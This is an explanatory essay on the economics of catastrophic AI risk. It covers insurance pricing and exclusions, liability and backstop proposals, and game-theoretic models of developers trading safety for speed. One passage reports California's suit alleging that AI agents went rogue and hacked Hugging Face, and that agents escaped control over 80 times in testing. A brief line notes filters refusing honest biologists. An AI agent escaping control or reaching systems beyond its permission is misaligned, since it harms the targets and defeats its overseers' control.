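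An accident could therefore raise or lower rivals' share prices, depending on whether investors expected the customers they gained or the new rules they faced to matter more. In the nuclear case, rivals' share prices fell. When that happens, the company that had the accident does not compensate its rivals' shareholders, just as it does not fully compensate the public. This adds another externality to those in the worked example and gives companies a financial reason to care about how safe their rivals are.

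Now that Anthropic is listed, a future accident at OpenAI would provide a more direct test than the one in July. Researchers would still have only one or two events and a handful of exposed companies to study, compared with dozens of utilities after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That accident was also large and sudden, and everyone heard about it within days. If the risk of an AI catastrophe rose gradually, researchers would have no such date to work with.

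## What insurers will and will not cover

Bond and share prices move for many reasons, so researchers can only estimate how much of a move reflects fear of AI. An insurer, by contrast, must set a dollar price before it covers a disaster, and it loses its own money if that price is too low. Insurers quote prices for small AI losses, but none will cover a developer for the largest ones.

### How insurers set a premium

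The price of a policy is roughly

premium = expected loss + cost of capital + expenses.

Capital is the money the insurer keeps for bad years, and its investors want a return for putting that money at risk. Expenses include selling policies, inspecting customers and handling claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for up to $1 million each, and each company has a 0.1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 21 in a year is below 0.1%, so $21 million is enough for almost any year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that $21 million, the insurer must pay them about $1 million, and each customer pays about $1,100 plus expenses.

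Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and that claims arise only if a defect in the model harms all of them at once. The chance is still 0.1% and the expected loss is still $10 million, but the bill, if it comes, is $10 billion. The table compares both cases with a single large policy:

| What the insurer has sold | Expected yearly loss | Money needed for a bad year | Yearly cost of that money | Premiums before expenses |
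|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 policies of $1 million, independent claims | $10 million | $21 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| One policy of $1 billion with a 1% chance of a claim | $10 million | $1 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| 10,000 policies of $1 million that all claim together | $10 million | $10 billion | $500 million | $510 million |

In the last case each customer would have to pay $51,000 for cover with an expected value of $1,000, and few would. The insurer could charge less by holding less capital. But if it held only $1 billion and the model failed, the judgment-proof problem would move from the developer to the insurer, which would go bankrupt and pay its customers about ten cents on the dollar.

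An insurer could easily sell 10,000 small policies without knowing which AI models its customers use, and so without knowing that one model's failure could trigger claims on many of them. A single $10 billion policy with a 0.1% chance of a claim would be just as dangerous, but the insurer would know it was taking that risk. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes the remark and compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty product disrupted many companies at once.

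### Which AI risks are insurable

Insurers have long used a checklist by the actuary Baruch Berliner to decide whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce it to six conditions:

- Losses happen by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are.
- They are mostly independent of one another.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
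- Customers can afford a premium that is high enough for the insurer.
- Customers do not cause the losses on purpose, or become careless once they have cover.

Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination, when a model states something false as fact, meets all six conditions for insurability. If one company's chatbot invents a refund policy and another's invents a legal case, neither mistake makes the other more likely. The failure of a model that thousands of companies rely on does not meet the conditions on independence, size or affordability.

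The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, was more pessimistic in 2025. According to CSIS, it found that generative AI as a whole fails three of Berliner's nine original criteria. Two are the maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, which means that customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. CSIS calls the third loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

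To show how unpredictable the losses are, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake video call, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. CSIS attributes all four to AI generating false content, but the settlement was over authors' copyright and the Arup loss was a fraud. Much of the range comes from putting different risks in one category, which would make an average loss hard to estimate in any line of insurance.

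### The exclusions of 2026

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to choose whether to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business if it injures someone or damages their property. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording much of the industry uses. According to National Law Review, the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

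A review of state filings found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Some exclusions are broader than the standard wording. The insurer W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI.

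These numbers overstate the retreat so far. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to use this one. The insurance broker Marsh, which negotiates for customers, wrote to leading insurers in autumn 2026 that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports the letter and adds that Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

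Most insured AI risk still falls under policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Aon puts the share at more than 90%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gives the same figure for AI agents. Aon staff helped write that report, so the two figures may not be independent. Companies with silent cover find out whether they are insured only when they make a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

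Two attempts to map what insurers cover give very different impressions. The Geneva Association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these exclusions have little to do with insurers avoiding AI. For example, a company needs a separate crime policy to cover stolen money, whether or not the thief used AI.

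Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including specialist AI insurance. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, 53% were explicitly covered, 28% were ambiguous and 20% were excluded. The researchers counted a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit. They found no product that covers an insurer's combined losses when one model fails for many customers.

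### Limits and exposures

A few specialists now sell AI insurance. Munich Re's aiSure has been available since 2018 and pays if a model's error rate rises above an agreed level. Armilla covers mistakes and hallucinations, and Testudo, which began selling policies in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. AIUC insures AI agents that pass its own safety standard. The amounts are small next to the possible losses:

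| Cover or exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla's limit for one customer | $25 million |
| Munich Re's and AIUC's limits | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| AIUC's estimate of direct damage from an AI catastrophe | about $100 billion |
| Potential liabilities of the largest developers | tens or hundreds of billions |

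The OpenAI figure dates from October 2025. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that people familiar with the cover disagreed about the amount. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that AIUC also estimates the wider economic damage from a catastrophe could reach trillions of dollars. The range in the last row comes from insurers that specialise in AI, which have a commercial reason to stress how much cover their customers lack. Liabilities of that size would also require courts to hold developers responsible for harms that few courts have considered yet.

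Still, the gap is too wide for sales talk to explain. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

In the prospectus it published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could suffer large uninsured losses. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay all of the copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties'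 losses without limit.

The warning is good evidence that Anthropic could not buy the cover, since it knows what insurers have offered it. But the passage gives no probability, and companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk before they sell shares.

Insurance matters less to Anthropic's ability to pay than it would to a small company's. The $107.3 billion Anthropic has raised in and alongside its listing is more than 300 times OpenAI's reported cover. Developers have also considered captives, insurance companies that they own. A captive can organise a company's savings, but it does not transfer the risk to anyone else unless it buys insurance itself.

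Smaller companies that use AI are more exposed. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital group that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the model could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and some others make an exception for intellectual property claims. For most other losses the customer needs its own insurance, and its insurer may have recently filed to exclude AI from coverage.

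### What missing cover proves

An insurer would refuse to cover an AI catastrophe it thought was likely, but it could also refuse for reasons that have little to do with the probability. In the first example, a 0.1% chance of disaster was enough to raise the premium to 51 times the expected loss, because all the claims came at once.

Uncertainty about the probability of a claim can also leave a risk uninsured. If experts put the chance of a $50 million claim somewhere between 0.1% and 1% a year, the expected annual loss is between $50,000 and $500,000. A cautious insurer bases its price on the higher figure. A customer who believes the lower figure considers that price ten times too high and does not buy.

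The problem gets worse if the insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. If half have a 0.1% risk and half a 1.9% risk, the average risk is 1% and the fair average price is again $500,000. The careful customers leave, and the insurer then has to charge the rest $950,000.

Better data would help with both problems, but it is scarce. A mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that most of their answers about AI rested on opinion, because insurers collect little information on how customers use it. Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos model add to the difficulty. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not test such models well enough to judge them.

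The exclusions also seem to have more to do with ordinary lawsuits than with catastrophe. According to Testudo's data, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, although from a small base. These suits concern issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and an insurer can want to avoid them without having a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

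Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. They could be right about most claims even if no one will insure a $100 billion disaster.

Even where insurers sell cover, the price is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Munich Re loses $50 million on a $50 million policy whether the customer's total loss is $60 million or $60 billion. Its premium depends on how likely losses are to reach the limit, but not on how far they might exceed it. The risk of human extinction would not raise the premium, because there would be no claims to pay.

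### Liability and the California suit

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If an AI causes $100 million of harm but the victims have a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the expected liability is $20 million, and the insurer bases its premium on that. The premium leaves out the other $80 million even if the insurer predicts the accident perfectly. Courts and legislatures therefore help determine how much of the risk insurers can include in their prices.

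California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far existing law reaches. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its development and testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a large number of people.

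The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that these were not 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

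California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalties would be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for every user reached by a misleading statement. The other demands could cost more. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models.

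California's nuisance claim is unusual because it concerns potential harm as well as harm already done. The break-in did little lasting damage, so ordinary compensation would be small. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If that argument succeeds, developers could face costs for taking a risk before it leads to a catastrophe.

Liability insurance is for accidents, so an insurer might refuse to cover an attack by arguing that it was "entirely foreseeable". David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could in some cases refuse to protect executives if staff had already reported the safety problem internally. He saw this as a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement. It would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report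 them in writing.

### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a more direct way to make developers pay for the risk of harm that no court could compensate afterwards. When an AI causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, so they could not escape the damages by going bankrupt.

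Suppose that each year a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which its developer could never pay for. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion), which would give it the right financial incentive.

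The size of the award depends on the 0.01% figure. At 0.001% the award should be $1 billion, and at 0.1%, $100 billion. A judge and jury would have to choose among these figures with no more data than the insurers have.

Another objection to compulsory insurance is that developers might be unable to buy it. A policy for the $10 billion award would need a limit 200 times as high as Munich Re's. If the law required that much cover and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Supporters can answer that a project should not go ahead if no insurer will cover it. But insurers may also refuse projects that are not too dangerous, because the losses are correlated or hard to estimate.

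The law could instead require only as much insurance as the market offers, and raise the amount as the market grows. A $300 million policy would help compensate people harmed by a startup. It would add little to what Anthropic can already pay, although the insurer might insist on inspecting Anthropic's models before issuing the policy.

Stricter liability need not apply to all AI. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests easing the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, which might include future self-driving cars.

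### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not provide enough cover for nuclear power plants. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. Since 2024, each plant site has carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million for each reactor. With about 95 reactors, that adds up to nearly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to the sum of these two amounts, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any larger loss.

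The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and owners pay into it only after an accident. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, also based on Price-Anderson. It cites a sketch in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which private insurers would cover about the first $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions and then the government. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but hold it until better data exist. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents. CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the research.

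Nuclear accidents are easier to fit into such a scheme than AI failures, because reactors are at known sites, one federal agency supervises them, and an accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause thousands of separate losses across the economy, and insurers, developers and the government could spend years arguing over whether they count as one catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion until January 2024, because the insurers claimed the attack was an act of war.

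There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five of them shared a $20 billion fund equally, each might have to pay $4 billion. That is less than 0.3% of Anthropic's value at its offer price, but it would ruin a startup.

### Whether a backstop subsidises risk

A government backstop is valuable to the companies it covers even in years when it pays nothing. If there is a 0.1% yearly chance that the government will have to pay $80 billion, the backstop is worth $80 million a year to those companies, minus any fee they pay for it. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, but that leaves out this value.

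A backstop can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes a $100 billion disaster and the courts hold it fully liable. Without a backstop, its shareholders lose $100 billion. With the five-company fund and a limit on liability like the one for nuclear plants, they lose $4 billion, which is 96% less, while the developer's rivals pay $16 billion and taxpayers pay most of the rest.

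A government backstop would weaken the incentive to be careful most when it covers losses that a large developer could have paid by itself. For losses beyond the company's total value, government money would help the victims without making the company much less careful. A better design would take the responsible company's own money first and charge riskier companies more for the guarantee. Neither measure would help with the $200 trillion disaster in the worked example, which is about five times the US government's debt.

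*Underwriting the Agent Economy* generally favours government involvement, but it warns that the American backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which industry pays before the government does.

Catastrophe bonds could raise private money to cover damage from AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Regulators could require developers to issue these bonds before granting them a licence.

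Catastrophe bonds are funded in advance, so payment doesn't depend on the insurer staying solvent. The bonds would also give researchers a market price for the risk of a particular AI disaster, which neither Treasuries nor shares provide. If investors demanded a yield three percentage points higher than on a safe bond, they would probably think the yearly chance of losing everything was below 3%, because part of the extra yield would be a risk premium. But such a bond could cover only a disaster that people survive and that its contract defines clearly.

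### Insurers as safety regulators

Insurers have made other industries safer. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American building codes still draw on its standards. Car insurers have funded crash tests since the twentieth century. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers could do the same for AI by refusing full cover to companies that do not manage its risks. It uses cyber insurance as its model because cyber insurers ask applicants detailed questions about security and charge less for good defences.

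Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the record of cyber insurance in 2025 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and coverage and rarely insisted on better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

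A questionnaire alone is therefore weak evidence that a customer is safer. CSIS accepts these findings but blames them on insurers' failure to share data or verify what customers told them. AIUC is trying to avoid the verification problem by requiring outside tests of AI agents every quarter. Weil worries that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors may shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that licensing would keep inspectors independent, and that an insurer relying on them would still have its own money at stake.

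But an insurer can lose only up to its policy limit. Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would prevent an average of $100 million in losses a year. An insurer with a $50 million limit would save only $50,000 of that, so it could discount the developer's premium by about that much at most. If the precaution cost $10 million, the developer would not take it for the discount, and the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

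Insurers are more likely to improve safety where accidents are common and losses are close to the policy limit. For example, they can learn which companies' customer-service agents give away refunds, and charge those companies more. For catastrophes, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to check one another's work, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer. But there would be only a handful of members, and each would have to let its closest rivals inspect its unreleased models.

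## Why companies might neglect safety or compete on it

How much an AI company spends on safety depends partly on its rivals. If they are close behind, it could lose its lead by spending an extra month on testing. But if their models are as capable as its own, a reputation for safety could win customers it can no longer win on capability. Economists have often modeled the race for the lead but have very rarely modeled competition on safety.

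### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

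A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

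s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They choose less safety when there are more teams or more enmity between them. They choose more safety when µ is larger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
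|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by skimping on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its level of safety according to the size of its lead, so a leader that is only narrowly ahead takes very few precautions.

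Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Reducing enmity either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, halving enmity lowers the risk in the table from 60% to 20%.

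How knowledge about rivals affects safety depends on the details of the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other may discover they are far apart and relax, or discover they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is enough to decide the race.

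### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a market worth $2 trillion. If both are careful, or both cut safety, they split it equally. If only one cuts safety, it gets to market first and takes $1.6 trillion. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one cuts safety and 20% if both do. The table gives each company's expected value in billions of dollars, with company A's first:

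| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 980, 980 | 360, 1,440 |
| **A cuts safety** | 1,440, 360 | 800, 800 |

If B is careful, A can raise its value from $980 billion to $1,440 billion by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets $360 billion by being careful and $800 billion by cutting safety too. So A cuts safety whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with $800 billion when it could have had $980 billion if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

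Only the probability of disaster matters in the table, not the size, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a stronger version of this result. When everyone shares the catastrophe and coming second is bad enough, the paper concludes, companies race no matter how large the catastrophe is.

If the probability of catastrophe is high enough, each company's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful. Suppose the risk is 40% if one company cuts safety and 50% if both do. Two careful companies expect $980 billion each, and one that cut safety alone would expect $960 billion, so neither has a reason to change. But if both cut safety, neither has a reason to change either, since each expects $500 billion and would expect only $240 billion by becoming careful alone.

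At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models the problem as a game. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when the companies have little trust, while two rational companies almost always stop when they have a lot. At levels of trust in between, either can happen, and better monitoring can at first do harm, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

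### When safer technology raises the risk

The two versions of the game also show how safety research can increase risk. In the more dangerous version, both companies are careful and the risk is 2%. Suppose researchers then make the fast approach much safer, so that the risk falls from 40% to 10% if one company uses it and from 50% to 20% if both do. The companies are now in the prisoner's dilemma, so both choose the fast approach and the risk rises from 2% to 20%.

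Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) shows how making a technology safer can increase total risk, an effect called risk compensation, in a model of a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. For tied competitors, the proof assumes that the weaker version carries little risk and works neither too well nor too badly. Total risk then rises when the powerful version becomes safe enough for the competitors to switch to it. After the switch, each further safety improvement reduces the risk.

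Safety research is most likely to backfire when it reduces risk enough to persuade a cautious developer to deploy a more powerful system, but not enough to make that system safe. This is less likely when enmity between developers is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed the more powerful system anyway. The possibility of backfiring is a poor argument against safety research at companies that already release their best models as fast as they can, though it applies better to a capability they are still holding back.

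### Whether companies can slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues have their teams choose a level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other for years and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed whenever they like while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If either company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

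Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows because of its own development at full speed, β the rate at which its rival's development reduces that profit, and g the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the risk λ is the same however far the companies are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. This is the extra growth they both get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety together.
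- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone, so above it even a company with a reckless rival would gain by slowing down.
- Between the two, companies may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.

If α is 20% a year, β is 15% and g is a half, the thresholds are 2.5% and 10% a year. The extinction risk Hubinger estimates could be little more than 1% a year, which would not be enough to slow these companies down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own profits, and note that any concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier.

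Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Information about rivals makes the world safer in this case because companies can punish a rival for cheating only if they find out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where competitors can't punish each other, such information makes the world more dangerous.

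Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In its scenario, three developers go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow the common speed limit that would maximise their own combined payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If they are free to race but must each devote 25% of their computing power to safety, up from 5%, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

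The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose the 18-month pace. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies are racing this hard. It is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, one company adopting the common speed limit alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partway. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan expects it to have little effect on speed because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

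In Gan's model, more companies make the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model that splits a fixed amount of resources among firms. They find that the more fragmented the industry is, the more of those resources go into speed instead of safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

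All these models depend on a large reward for getting ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons to expect one: early users generate data that improves the model, a company with better AI can use it to do research faster, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. An opposing argument published in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, is that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up those competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a leader.

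Choi and colleagues also find that companies are more likely to release too early when their technologies are alike. If one company's model turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so the rival will be a serious competitor and the company has an advantage in reaching the market first. But similarity can also make companies release too late. If a rival's release would reveal whether both models are safe, each may prefer to let the other take the risk. That argument assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe model after one bad period, which wouldn't help if the first failure were irreversible.

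### Standing out when models are alike

Similar products also push down prices. Suppose several developers sell equally good models that cost $2 per million tokens to run (a token is a word or part of one). Any developer that charges $2.20 will lose customers to one that charges $2.10, and prices will keep falling until they are close to $2. Nobody then earns enough to train the next model. Economists call this commoditisation. A company can escape it by offering something that buyers value and its rivals lack.

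Safety could set one developer's model apart from its rivals. Suppose the rival models each cost $2 to run, sell for $2 and are worth $2.10 to a buyer. A more reliable model costs $2.60 to run but is worth $3.00, because employees spend less time correcting it. The extra 60 cents is a safety tax, which is what a developer gives up in money, speed or performance to make its model safer. Buyers gain 10 cents of value from a rival's model, so the reliable one can sell for up to $2.90 and match that gain. At that price it earns a margin of 30 cents, while the others earn nothing.

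Competition may even lead businesses that use AI to spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Because some of its gain is their loss, the industry as a whole benefits less than the agency does. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risk.

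### How buyers can tell

The reliable model earns its 30 cents only if buyers can tell that it is reliable. George Akerlof explained what happens otherwise in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. If half the models on sale are reliable and buyers cannot tell which, a model is worth $2.55 to them on average. A reliable one costs $2.60 to run, so its developer loses money and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only unreliable models are left and will pay at most $2.10, even though many of them would have paid $2.90 for a reliable one.

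A good seller can solve this problem by doing something that would be too expensive for a bad one, which economists call costly signalling. A warranty is one example. If a reliable model causes a serious error for 1% of customers and an unreliable one for 10%, a promise to pay $1,000 for each error costs the reliable developer an average of $10 per customer and the unreliable one $100. If customers will pay $50 more for the warranty, only the reliable developer gains by offering it, so buyers can treat the warranty as a sign of reliability without understanding anything about AI.

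Audits and published evaluations can work the same way, provided a careless developer would fail them or have to spend a lot to pass. An evaluation is a weak signal if the developer designs it, runs it and chooses whether to publish the results. Giving outsiders access is a stronger signal because a company with something to hide has more to lose by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

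These signals get weaker as the danger gets rarer and larger. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million, and the attempts have to resemble the situation in which the model would fail. A warranty against catastrophe is an even weaker signal, because the developer could not pay for the damage.

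### Reliability and catastrophic risk

Even a buyer who could measure catastrophic risk perfectly would have little reason to pay to reduce it. A business that buys a more reliable model gets the benefit itself, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who bought the cheaper model.

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could raise its prices by 10% to fund the $5 billion precaution from the worked example, which would be worth $100 billion to the world. A customer with 1,000 employees and a $1 million bill would then pay $100,000 more. That money would provide $2 million of expected safety benefits worldwide, but the customer's employees are about one eight-millionth of the world's population, so their share would be worth 25 cents.

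Some precautions make the product worse for the customer. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with pathogens protects strangers, but it will sometimes refuse to help an honest biologist. More generally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and longer testing may lose them customers to less cautious rivals.

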